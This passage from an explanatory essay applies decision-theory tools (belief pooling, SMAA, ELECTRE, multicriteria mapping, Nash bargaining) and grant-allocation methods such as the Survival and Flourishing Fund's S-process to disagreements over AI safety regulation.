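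Geometric averaging avoids this. The government multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It gets 50 per cent before the failed test and 80 per cent after it, whether it averages first or updates first. For cases with at least three possible states of the world, Dietrich proved that a group can follow expected utility and update consistently only if it combines values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric average. The proof assumes that small changes in people's preferences never make the group's preferences jump, and that the group respects unanimity when its members share all their beliefs.

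Dietrich makes the Pareto condition this narrow because people can agree about a risk for conflicting reasons. Everyone might believe Brexit would harm the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

Geometric averaging has its own problem, because the result depends on how finely analysts divide the possibilities. Suppose the developers' 10 per cent is entirely about cyberattacks and the public's 90 per cent is entirely about engineered diseases. If analysts treat "dangerous" as a single possibility, its combined probability is 50 per cent. If they list the two dangers separately, each danger gets a probability of zero from one of the groups, so both products are zero and the combined probability that the model is safe becomes 100 per cent. An ordinary average gives 50 per cent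 either way. Dietrich points out that people's own estimates also tend to shift when they see a more detailed list, so ordinary averaging is less stable in practice than in theory. Even so, a government combining estimates of catastrophe should be wary of a method in which one group's zero overrides another group's high estimate.

Some theorists still defend the full Pareto condition because they doubt that anyone can separate people's beliefs from their values by watching what they choose. One citizen may support the testing law because she thinks danger is likely. Another may support it because she cares far more about what happens if the models are dangerous, even though she thinks that unlikely. If their choices are the only evidence, the idea of agreement for the wrong reasons means little, and the government should follow the agreement.

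But governments can also ask people about their beliefs and values. Polls that show strong American support for AI safety rules do not record what respondents expect to happen without the rules. Pollsters could ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they would still want the rules if the chance were one in a thousand.

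## Comparing interventions without agreed weights

Developers, regulators and the public may still disagree on the weights after careful questioning. A government can then look for conclusions that hold under any weights, or at least under every set of weights that a party to the dispute would defend.

### Dominance

The easiest case is dominance, where one option beats another on some goals and loses on none. Suppose the government had two designs for outside audits that found the same faults, one in 54 days and the other in 70. Every group would prefer the faster design, so nobody would need to discuss weights.

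*Multi-criteria analysis* warns that dominance is rare in practice, and it becomes rarer as people add goals. If each goal were equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others, one option would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three goals and one time in 512 with ten. In the four-option example, dominance rules out none of the options.

A dominated option can still be the second best. The slower audit design might beat everything except the faster one, so a government drawing up a shortlist could sensibly keep it in case the evaluators behind the faster design pulled out.

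The manual also describes two mistakes people make when they read a table of scores without weights. In both, they make a judgement about weights without noticing. Some add up each row, which treats every goal as equally important. Others strike out any option with a very low score, which means deciding how low is too low.

### Partial agreement about weights

Where dominance fails, officials can work out which weights would favour each option in a pair. Reporting beats audits whenever preventing catastrophe has less than half the weight. Reporting also scores 20 points higher than voluntary policies on catastrophe and 80 points higher on everyday harm, but 20 points lower on speed. Voluntary policies therefore come out ahead only if

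20s > 20c + 80h

where c, h and s are the weights on catastrophe, everyday harm and speed. Nobody who gives speed half the weight or less can satisfy that.

Comparing the other pairs in the same way shows that reporting ranks first for anyone who gives catastrophe less than half the weight and speed no more than half. The developers and the regulators both meet these conditions, although their weights are quite different. The citizens' panel does not, because it gives catastrophe a weight of 0.7.

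The three groups all rank reporting above voluntary policies but agree on no other pair. Because the totals are weighted sums, any compromise between the three sets of weights would also rank reporting higher. A government could therefore rule out voluntary policies as its single choice without deciding how much each group should count.

The main remaining question is whether catastrophe deserves more than half the weight. People who would give it 0.35 and people who would give it 0.45 would both choose reporting, so their difference doesn't affect the choice. If catastrophe does deserve more than half, the waiting period ranks first once the weight on catastrophe passes 0.6 minus a fifth of the weight on speed, and audits rank first in the narrow band between 0.5 and that threshold.

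### Acceptability analysis

With ten goals and twenty options, nobody could work through the pairs by hand. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) proposed a method that a computer can carry out, now usually called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). Analysts usually start by asking people for weights. In SMAA, they instead calculate which weights would make each option the best, and then describe those weights to the people who have to decide.

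In practice, a computer draws thousands of random sets of weights, calculates each option's total for each set, and counts how often each option comes first. With only three goals, an analyst can find the exact answer with geometry. Every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on a different goal. Each option wins in one region of the triangle, and that region's share of the triangle's area is the option's acceptability.

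The table gives the results for the four-option example when every set of weights is equally likely. The last column shows the average of the weights that put each option first, which Lahdelma and colleagues call the central weight vector.

| Intervention | First | Second | Third | Last | Typical weights of its supporters (catastrophe, everyday harm, speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 65% | 13% | 22% | 0% | 0.23, 0.44, 0.33 |
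| Mandatory waiting period | 20% | 2% | 19% | 58% | 0.70, 0.13, 0.17 |
| Voluntary safety policies | 10% | 20% | 28% | 42% | 0.17, 0.07, 0.77 |
| Outside audits | 5% | 65% | 30% | 0% | 0.53, 0.30, 0.17 |

The original method counted only how often each option came first, which penalises compromises. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) extended it to every rank in *SMAA-2* because first places can favour extreme options that lack majority support. Audits, a compromise, come first 5 per cent of the time. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, mentions that figure as a possible cut-off below which an option is hardly worth considering. But audits come second 65 per cent of the time and never last, while the waiting period comes last more than half the time.

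SMAA can also account for uncertain scores. An option's confidence factor is the probability that it comes first at its supporters' typical weights, given the uncertainty in the scores. Suppose the audits' score for preventing catastrophe is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80. At their supporters' typical weights in the table, audits need more than 55 to beat reporting, so their confidence factor is about 63 per cent. Reporting has a confidence factor of 100 per cent because it wins at its supporters' typical weights whatever the audits' score. Tervonen advises collecting better data before choosing an attractive option with a low confidence factor.

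*A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development* (Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen, 1999) uses the method to compare plans for Helsinki's cargo harbour. The planners could not ask the decision-makers for their preferences, so the paper describes the typical weights that would favour each plan.

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) re-ranks the 62 countries in the Global AI Index, the media company Tortoise's ranking of countries by AI capacity. Countries that do badly in such an index can blame the weights, so the paper uses many sets of weights and ranks the countries by Condorcet's method, which compares them in pairs.

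In the four-option example, ranking the options by pairwise wins across all the weights puts reporting first, audits second, voluntary policies third and the waiting period last. Ranking them by how often each comes first, using the same scores and weights, puts the waiting period second and audits last.

### Why 65 per cent is not a probability of being right

The table's 65 per cent is the share of possible weights under which incident reporting is the best choice. It is not the probability that incident reporting is best, because nobody draws their values at random. The members of the citizens' panel know roughly what they want, and for them the waiting period is best, even though other interventions are best across most of the triangle.

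The results also depend heavily on the assumption that all weights are equally likely. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) calls this assumption "not necessarily true" and proposes an alternative. Analysts would ask a decision-maker to compare some options they know well, find the weights that fit the answers, and give more probability to weights near the average of those. This would help a single minister, but three groups who gave different answers would end up with three different distributions.

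The next table shows how often each intervention comes first under different assumptions. The scores for preventing catastrophe and everyday harm never change.

| Assumption | Incident reporting | Waiting period | Voluntary policies | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equally likely | 65% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Only weights that rank catastrophe first, everyday harm second and speed third | 25% | 53% | 0% | 22% |
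| Only mixtures of the three groups' own weights | 67% | 16% | 0% | 17% |
| All weights, with a 360-day moratorium added to the options | 59% | 32% | 1% | 8% |
| All weights, with catastrophe split into three goals | 29% | 60% | 3% | 9% |

The second row shows how much a little information about weights can matter. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from a European project on the safety of medicines, describes a similar exercise for the weight-loss drug rimonabant. The analysts ran the model first with no information about weights, then with a plausible range for each weight, and then with only their order of importance.

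Nobody would pick the moratorium in the fourth row, because the waiting period dominates it. The two prevent catastrophe and everyday harm equally well, but the moratorium takes four times as long. Including the moratorium still raises the waiting period's score by 12 points, because it stretches the speed scale from 90 days to 360, so the same weight on speed counts for less per day. Tervonen warns of this effect and concludes that analysts must not choose their scales arbitrarily.

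In the last row, splitting the catastrophe goal raises its average weight to three-fifths, as it did for the group that weighted every goal equally. An analyst could therefore make the waiting period win by splitting that goal, without changing any scores.

The zeros are more dependable than the other figures. Voluntary policies do not come first under any mixture of the three groups' weights, so their figure is zero however likely each mixture is. That result depends only on the scores and on what the groups said, whereas the 67 per cent for reporting also depends on treating all the mixtures as equally likely.

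### Outranking and vetoes

A weighted sum lets good results on some goals make up for a terrible result on another. Many people think some results are too bad to make up for, and outranking methods allow for this. Bernard Roy began developing these methods in France in the 1960s. The best known are the ELECTRE methods.

ELECTRE methods still need weights, but a weaker kind. Tervonen explains that an ELECTRE weight works like a number of votes for a goal and does not set a rate of exchange between goals. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on goals that hold enough of the votes and is not far worse on any goal. The second condition acts as a veto.

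Suppose the regulators require 0.6 of the votes and veto any shortfall of more than 50 points. With their weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

- Reporting outranks audits. It wins on everyday harm and speed, which hold 0.6 of the votes, and is 40 points behind on catastrophe.
- Audits outrank the waiting period for the same reasons.
- Reporting does not outrank the waiting period. It has the votes, but it is 80 points behind on catastrophe.
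- The waiting period does not outrank reporting either, because it has only 0.4 of the votes.

ELECTRE classes reporting and the waiting period as incomparable. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests that "difficult to compare" would be a better label, since the cause may only be missing information. With the label "incomparable", officials at least don't have to declare the two equally good or drop one of them. Reporting is still the regulators' choice because it is the only option that outranks another and is not outranked itself.

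For the panel, the waiting period has 0.7 of the votes against every other option, but it trails each of them by at least 60 points on some goal. The veto, set at 50 points, therefore blocks it in every comparison, and audits become the panel's choice. If the panel set the veto at 70 points, the waiting period would outrank audits and come first again.

This sensitivity is the usual criticism of the methods. Someone has to choose the thresholds, and no theory determines what they should be. *Multi-criteria analysis* works through a case with ten options and makes the thresholds stricter in 10 per cent steps. Two options survive every round, so the method never narrows the choice to one. The manual notes that in practice the outcome does not seem very sensitive to how analysts adjust the thresholds, but it clearly can be with four options and such uneven scores.

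Unlike multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT), ELECTRE is not derived from stated conditions on preferences, and its results can look odd. For the regulators, reporting outranks audits and audits outrank the waiting period, but reporting does not outrank the waiting period.

Supporters reply that this is how people judge. Tervonen gives the example of a car buyer who ignores a 20-euro difference on a 10,000-euro car and sees cars at two million and three million euros as equally unaffordable. ELECTRE has thresholds for both cases. *Electre Methods* also stresses that the two tests take account of reasons against an option as well as reasons for it. Even the British manual, which prefers weighted sums for most public decisions, concedes that the veto reflects a political problem, since a policy that is dreadful for one group attracts fierce lobbying and may be impossible to carry out, however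 high its total score.

### Mapping the disagreement

SMAA and ELECTRE both start from one list of goals, which people like Sacks and Casar would not agree on. Multicriteria mapping, developed by Andy Stirling at the University of Sussex, lets each participant write their own list and never combines the answers into a single ranking.

Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, used multicriteria mapping during the British controversy over genetically modified (GM) food. The twelve participants came from GM firms, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations. Sue Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, a campaign group. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, a strategy director at Unilever, the food company, took part in the project.

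The researchers interviewed each participant for two to three hours about ways of growing oilseed rape. The six basic options included organic farming, conventional farming and GM crops under different rules. Participants could add up to six of their own, and nine people added seventeen in all. Each participant chose up to twelve criteria, gave every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each, and weighted the criteria. The researchers then calculated a weighted sum for each person separately.

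*Multi-criteria analysis* reports that switching between optimistic and pessimistic scores changed the study's rankings relatively little, as did large changes in the weights. The choice and definition of the criteria mattered far more, and many of the criteria lay outside the scope of official risk assessments.

This finding is awkward for acceptability analysis, which tries every possible weight on a fixed list of goals. If people disagree mainly because their lists differ, varying the weights misses the main source of disagreement. But the finding comes from a single study of twelve people, who set their weights by intuition instead of by swing questions, so the weights may have been too crude to show their real influence.

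Mapping can also reveal options that are nobody's favourite but that most people find acceptable. In the GM study, organic farming did reasonably well from most perspectives, while continuing with intensive farming without GM crops often ranked poorly. The University of Sussex reports that in a 2012 study, proposals to engineer the climate consistently did worse than cutting emissions, despite wide uncertainty and disagreement among the specialists and citizens who took part.

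For AI, Sacks could add the cost to a new firm as a criterion, and Casar could add a permanent ban as an option. Their rankings would probably still conflict, but officials would learn whether any option did acceptably well in both, which nobody can tell from the two men's public statements.

Mapping can only find options that someone has already listed. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, addressed this problem for a German university that wanted a carbon-free energy supply. They interviewed eleven stakeholders about their goals, used a computer model to generate 691 energy systems based on those goals, and ranked the systems by each stakeholder's preferences. Engineers can model a campus energy system well enough to do this. Nobody has a comparable model of AI regulation, so people would have to invent the options.

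The manual warns officials not to base a decision on a mapping study. The study's results can show why people disagree and which compromises deserve a closer look, but a minister still has to make the decision.

### When neither option seems better

Even after gathering the evidence and thinking hard, a government may find that neither of two interventions, such as audits and the waiting period, seems better. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases.

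Options are incomparable only if neither is better and they are not equally good. Options without a common unit can still be compared. For example, no unit measures both an hour of a clerk's time and a national blackout, but everyone would give up the hour to prevent the blackout.

The small-improvement argument is the standard case for thinking that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a citizen has studied audits and the waiting period and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. But when the audits are made one day faster, the citizen prefers them to the original audits and still does not find them better than the waiting period. The original two options were therefore not equal.

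A weighted sum cannot represent this citizen's preferences. If the totals tie at 58 and speed has a weight of 0.1, making audits a day faster raises their total by about a tenth of a point, which is enough to rank audits first.

One reply is that the citizen doesn't know which option is better. A tiny improvement to one option would not resolve that doubt, just as learning that a runner has slightly better shoes would not tell you who will win a close race. This reply is strong for AI, because much about the effects of audits and waiting periods is unknown. It is weaker if the citizen still couldn't say which option was better after learning exactly what each would do.

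John Broome offers a different reply in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). He thinks "better than" is vague in such cases, like "bald". Audit regimes could be ranked from useless to nearly perfect and each compared with the same waiting period. The waiting period is better than the useless regimes and worse than the nearly perfect ones, with a doubtful zone in between. This zone seems unlikely to have sharp edges. Broome argues that if its edges are vague, the comparison must be vague throughout the zone.

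His argument depends on the principle that if it is plainly false that audits are better, and not plainly false that the waiting period is better, then the waiting period is better. Near a vague edge of a zone of definite incomparability, it would be unclear whether the waiting period was better. But if audits were definitely not better there, the principle would imply that the waiting period was better, which contradicts the case being unclear. So a zone of definite incomparability can't have vague edges. Erik Carlson and other critics reject the principle, and the argument fails without it.

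Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal, being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly beat Michelangelo. But Mozart is obviously comparable with Talentlessi, her name for a terrible painter. Chang imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the one before, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She argues that one small step could not turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

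Luke Elson objects that this reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet doing so repeatedly eventually leaves a single grain. If small steps can add up to a change there, they may also do so in Chang's series.

The dispute affects what governments should do. If the citizen lacks knowledge, the government should pay for research. If Broome is right, no research will find the answer, and officials can reasonably draw a line somewhere, as the law does when it sets a voting age. If the options are on a par, either choice is defensible, but the government should stick to the one it makes. Suppose it replaces audits with a waiting period that is no worse, then replaces the waiting period with a slower kind of audit that is no worse than the waiting period. Each change looks acceptable, but the slower audits are worse than the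 original ones.

Amartya Sen thinks governments can often act without resolving these disagreements. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he argued for partial orderings, which rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. One way to build a partial ordering is to keep only the rankings that hold under every reasonable set of weights. For the three groups, the only such ranking puts reporting above voluntary policies. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, concerns methods that must rank every pair.

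Sen also distinguishes choosing the best option from choosing one that no other option beats. Voluntary policies fail the second test, while reporting, audits and the waiting period all pass. Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story, starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, although either would have been a sensible choice.

The method's weakness is that it depends on which weights count as "reasonable". One lobbyist who put 0.9 of the weight on speed and split the rest evenly would prefer voluntary policies to reporting by 91 to 78. If the government counted those weights, no two interventions would be ranked the same way by everyone. Someone has to decide which views are too extreme to count, and that decision can be as contentious as choosing the weights. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen proposes settling such questions through public reasoning, in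 which people have to defend their priorities to others. This would probably exclude the lobbyist's weights, but not the panel's or the developers'.

### Agreeing on what to report

Medical trials of treatments for the same disease used to measure different outcomes, such as pain, swelling or the results of a blood test, which made the treatments hard to compare. Researchers now address this with core outcome sets. A core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial for a given condition should measure and report. Researchers can add other outcomes, and they don't have to agree on how much each one matters.

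Rheumatologists agreed on one of the earliest core outcome sets in the 1990s. It covers tender joints, swollen joints, pain, disability, overall assessments by the patient and the doctor, and a blood test for inflammation, plus X-rays in trials lasting a year or more. Most new drug trials for rheumatoid arthritis came to use it, but uptake of sets for many other conditions has been much lower. The COMET Initiative, founded in 2010, promotes such sets across medicine.

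Researchers usually build a core outcome set by listing the outcomes in past trials and asking patients and clinicians to rate each one from 1 to 9. Under a common rule, they keep an outcome if at least 70 per cent of people rate it 7 or more and fewer than 15 per cent rate it 3 or less. These ratings make poor weights, but researchers use them only to choose which outcomes are worth measuring, which is much easier than agreeing on weights.

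The choice of participants matters a good deal. Patients who joined a rheumatology meeting in 2002 said that fatigue, which the experts had left off the list, was among their worst problems.

An equivalent for AI would begin with the same exercise, involving developers, regulators, members of the public and small firms. They might list days of delay per model, compliance costs for companies with fewer than 50 staff, confirmed cases of fraud and injury, and serious faults that evaluators found before release. Each measure would need a precise definition. Otherwise, two countries that tried outside audits could report delays that were not comparable, because one counted from the end of training and the other from the day the auditors arrived.

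Catastrophe would be the hardest entry to define. Doctors can count deaths, but an AI list would have to use proxies, and the parties disagree about which proxies are informative. The list could include several, such as results on an agreed set of dangerous-capability tests and the number of days evaluators had access to the model. Companies would then have an incentive to do well on the listed measures and neglect the rest, so whoever kept the list would have to revise it as models changed.

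Medicine also has randomised trials, in which the comparison group shows what would have happened without the treatment. Nobody will randomly assign AI laws to countries, but governments could introduce a rule for some companies before others, or agree in advance to collect the same figures for a year before and after it takes effect.

Someone would also have to require the reports. In medicine, funders and journals can ask researchers to use a core set of outcomes. For AI, a regulator could make reporting the listed outcomes a condition of a licence or an audit, but only in its own country. Companies would also resist publishing figures that helped their rivals.

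The groups would still argue about which outcomes to list, and the GM study suggests they would argue hardest about this, since an outcome that nobody reports is easy to ignore. But accepting another outcome on the list is a much smaller concession than accepting a weight. Sacks could accept a count of dangerous faults, and Casar a figure for small firms' costs, without either changing his view of what matters most.

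## Dividing a budget or bargaining instead of ranking

People who will never agree on what matters most can still divide a budget. A foundation with $30 million can pay for both outside audits and defences against engineered diseases without deciding which matters more, and let the people who favour each one choose the best projects of that kind. They only have to agree on shares. Splitting also makes sense for a person with one settled ranking, because the first $100,000 an organisation receives usually does more than the tenth $100,000, so giving the whole budget to the top project is seldom the best use of it.

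### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides grants this way. Its money in 2025 came from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn developed the method with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. They called it the S-process, with the S standing for "simulation". It works roughly like this:

1. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, read applications. For each one they assess, they draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and the shape of the curve in between.
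2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct the first dollar, the second and so on.
4. A computer program hands out the money in small steps, say $1,000 at a time. Each step goes to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves rate highest at that point, and then to the applicant whom that recommender's curves rate highest. Both values then fall a little, and the program repeats the step until the money runs out.
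5. Tallinn looks at the result and can change the final amounts.

Doubling all of a recommender's numbers would change nothing, because the program compares each recommender's numbers only with that person's other numbers. So nobody has to compare one recommender's values with another's. Tallinn still has to decide how much money each of them should direct, which is a judgement about whom to trust.

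The fund also runs separate tracks, with six recommenders on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, which it created in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) defines a society as fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances, and as free when people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The fund gives each of these two values reviewers who hold it strongly because left-leaning or right-leaning groups become the main champions of some values, and a panel looking for bipartisan consensus may then under-represent those values even if everyone would benefit from them.

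### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the fund's estimate of $10–20 million. Part of the money went through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an artificial evaluator whose curves average everyone's, scaled to give each person equal influence.

| Who recommended the money | Estimate beforehand | Recommended |
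|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Synthetic mean | none given | $3.58 million |

Recommenders could fund applications from any track, and often did, so this table is not a verdict on freedom and fairness. Applications aimed only at freedom got $1.11 million in total from all the recommenders, and those aimed only at fairness got $3.6 million. The largest share, $18.91 million, went to applications that targeted neither. The Freedom Track's total mostly reflects how much Tallinn deferred to three particular people. About $29 million of the round went to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), so the recommenders disagreed mainly about how to make AI go well and much less about whether to work on it.

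They disagreed a great deal about individual organisations.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI, a safety research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

The MIRI row shows what looks like the sharpest split, but differences in judgement may not be the only cause. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. In an earlier round, recommenders could not fund organisations where they had a conflict of interest. If the same rule applied in 2025, only four people on that track could have backed MIRI. Also, $1.392 million of MIRI's total was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if MIRI raised as much from other donors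 by the end of the year. Such pledges made up 28 per cent of the round. The SecureDNA row is probably better evidence of a difference in judgement.

### One enthusiast or the average

The fund designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than those that every recommender is excited to fund. No recommender has a veto. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation.

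The case for this design is that good unusual projects often have one informed supporter and several people who haven't looked at them closely. Averaging their ratings counts the others' lack of interest as evidence against the project. The drawback is that one person's mistake is enough to get a bad project funded. If each of twelve recommenders independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a worthless project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 46 per cent. That risk may be acceptable when the worst result is wasted money, but it is much less so when a project could do harm.

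An invented example shows another, less obvious drawback. Three recommenders each direct $50,000. Each has a favourite project and rates its first dollar at 10, while the other two rate it at 0. All three rate the first dollar to a fourth project at 5. Every rating above zero falls steadily as the project's funding rises, reaching zero at $200,000.

| Project | Each recommender funds their own top choice | One budget, using average curves |
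|---|---|---|
| Each of the three favourites | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| The shared second choice | $0 | $82,000 |

By their own ratings, all three recommenders get about 23 per cent more good from the average. Each gains from what the others put into the shared project, but none will fund it while a favourite still looks better. Outside audits, which many people in the four-option example would rank second, could lose out in this way. FAR AI's grant suggests that the synthetic mean helps shared projects get funded in practice, since its recommendation for FAR AI was far larger than those of the three tracks combined. However, the synthetic mean directed only about a tenth of the money.

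Each recommender in the S-process still has to weigh several goals against each other. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that one figure for the value of a dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications to keep track of. A member of that year's Main Track was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal*, which praises the basic idea but reports that some recommenders' curves clearly did not represent their views. One recommender had set the value of further money to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant, and changed this after a colleague objected. (A commenter who thought this might refer to them said that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the post.) The Main Track member guesses that the fund's grants achieve over half the value that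 a better system could get from the same budget. The curves are therefore noisy, and a recommendation of $46,000 is less precise than it looks.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. This included $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million for each of the other two tracks. It also included new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2–4 million, and these rounds had their own recommenders.

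### Several funders, or several worldviews

The same method can serve funders who disagree. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform where any number of donors enter the order in which they would fund projects or evaluators. Donors can't block each other's grants, and when two want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor giving away $1 million wants a project to have $100,000, and a donor giving away $3 million wants it to have $150,000. They pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the larger donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Habryka expected $15–25 million in the first round.

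A single foundation can also divide its budget between views that it finds plausible itself. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has done this for years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it at the time, explained why in a 2016 post, *Worldview Diversification*. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that animals' suffering matters a great deal, or that most of what matters lies in the far future. The foundation puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, instead of funding only the one that scores highest in a single calculation.

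A simplified case shows why a foundation might want to divide its budget. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that future generations matter so much that a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on preventing fraud. Otherwise, the two dollars do about the same good. On average, the extinction dollar does about 100 times as much good, so following the calculation means spending the whole budget on the basis of a view the foundation thinks is probably wrong. Dividing the budget avoids this, but it doesn't show where the calculation went wrong, and someone who trusts the calculation will see the division as hedging that gives up expected good.

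The two approaches differ in who holds the views. Tallinn's recommenders are separate people who can argue and change each other's minds, and Tallinn can shift money between them each year as their track records build up. A foundation that divides its own budget has to represent every view itself, which makes it easier to leave the shares unchanged. Neither approach provides a formula for setting the shares. If a government split a safety budget between developers, regulators and a citizens' panel, the three groups would argue about the shares instead of the weights, although each would get something.

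Dividing money works badly when the projects oppose each other. Suppose one donor spends $1 million on a campaign for a ban on superintelligence and another spends $1 million on a campaign against it. If the campaigns cancel out, both donors would have done better by making a deal to fund something they both wanted, such as a database of AI fraud.

### Bargaining over a law

A law is harder to divide than a budget. For example, a company either has to wait before releasing a new model or doesn't, whatever share of the population wanted the wait. But the groups can still look for a law they all prefer to having no agreement.

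In the four-option example, suppose companies will keep their voluntary safety policies unless the groups agree on something else. The table shows how many points each group would gain or lose, scored with its own weights.

| Change from voluntary policies to | Developers | Regulators | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +12 | +36 | +28 |
| Outside audits | −4 | +28 | +44 |
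| Mandatory waiting period | −24 | +12 | +56 |

Only incident reporting makes every group better off. The panel would gain 44 points from audits, but the developers would lose 4 and refuse. This conclusion doesn't require comparing a developer's point with a citizen's, because each group only checks whether its own total goes up.

When several deals would help everyone, the groups need a way to choose between them. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the groups' gains and choosing the deal with the largest product. He proved that for two parties, only this rule meets four conditions. No other available deal should be better for everyone. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. Changing the units of one party's utility should not change the deal. Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen anyway should make no difference. The result extends to more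 than two parties. The condition about units matters most here. If the developers multiplied all their utilities by ten, every product would be ten times as large and the same deal would still win, whereas adding the gains could pick a different deal.

### Whose status quo?

One objection is that bargaining favours whoever already likes things as they are. The developers rate voluntary policies at 54, so they can hold out for a deal they rate higher. The panel rates them at 14, so almost anything is an improvement for it. If the waiting period were already law, the panel would be the one refusing every change. Any of the other three options would stay in place if a country started with it, because moving away from it would make at least one group worse off.

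The usual reply is that an agreement has to be voluntary. A party won't sign a deal that leaves it worse off, however fair the deal looks to others, and Nash's rule is about what parties could accept given their alternatives. This is a strong reply for a treaty between the United States and China, since nobody can force either to sign. It is much weaker for a national law, because a legislature can overrule developers, and citizens who bear some of the risk of a catastrophe never agreed to voluntary policies.

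A negotiation therefore depends on what each group expects to happen if the talks fail, which may differ from what happens now. Suppose that if they fail, either an alarmed legislature imposes the waiting period or voluntary policies stay in place. The next table treats the totals as utilities so that they also apply to gambles. It lists gains for developers, regulators and the panel, in that order.

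| Chance of a waiting period if talks fail | Gains from incident reporting | Gains from outside audits | Acceptable to every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12, 36, 28 | −4, 28, 44 | Reporting |
| 45% | 22.8, 30.6, 2.8 | 6.8, 22.6, 18.8 | Both |
| 60% | 26.4, 28.8, −5.6 | 10.4, 20.8, 10.4 | Audits |

Developers start to accept audits once they think the chance of a waiting period is above one in six. The panel stops accepting reporting once it thinks that chance is above one in two. At 45 per cent both deals are possible, and Nash's rule picks audits because the product of the two sides' gains is about 2,889, compared with 1,954 for reporting.

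The talks can also collapse because each side is optimistic about what the legislature would do. If the developers put the chance of a waiting period at 10 per cent and the panel puts it at 60, the developers will refuse audits and the panel will refuse reporting, like two litigants who each expect to win in court. A neutral forecast of the legislature's decision might help them more than another round of questions about values.

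Nash's rule has its own weakness, which is that its result depends on the number of parties. Suppose that large and small developers negotiated separately but had the same totals. At 45 per cent, the developers' gain would count twice in each product, and reporting would beat audits by about 44,500 to 19,600. A government that used the rule would have to decide who counts as a party, and industry would have a good reason to form more trade associations.

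### Packages

So far the groups have chosen from a fixed set of options. Negotiators usually do better by changing the options, and sometimes a small change is enough. Audits leave the developers 4 points worse off than voluntary policies because they take 54 days. If auditors finished in 46 days or less with the same results, all three groups would gain, though the developers only slightly.

Other deals need a trade. Suppose incident reporting is in place and someone proposes two additions. Auditing only the most capable models would raise the score for preventing catastrophe by 30 points and lower the score for speed by 20. Exempting small firms from reporting would raise the speed score by 15 and lower the score for everyday harm by 20.

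| Addition to incident reporting | Developers | Regulators | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the most capable models | −1 | +8 | +19 |
| Exemption for small firms | +3.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Both | +2.5 | +3 | +16.5 |

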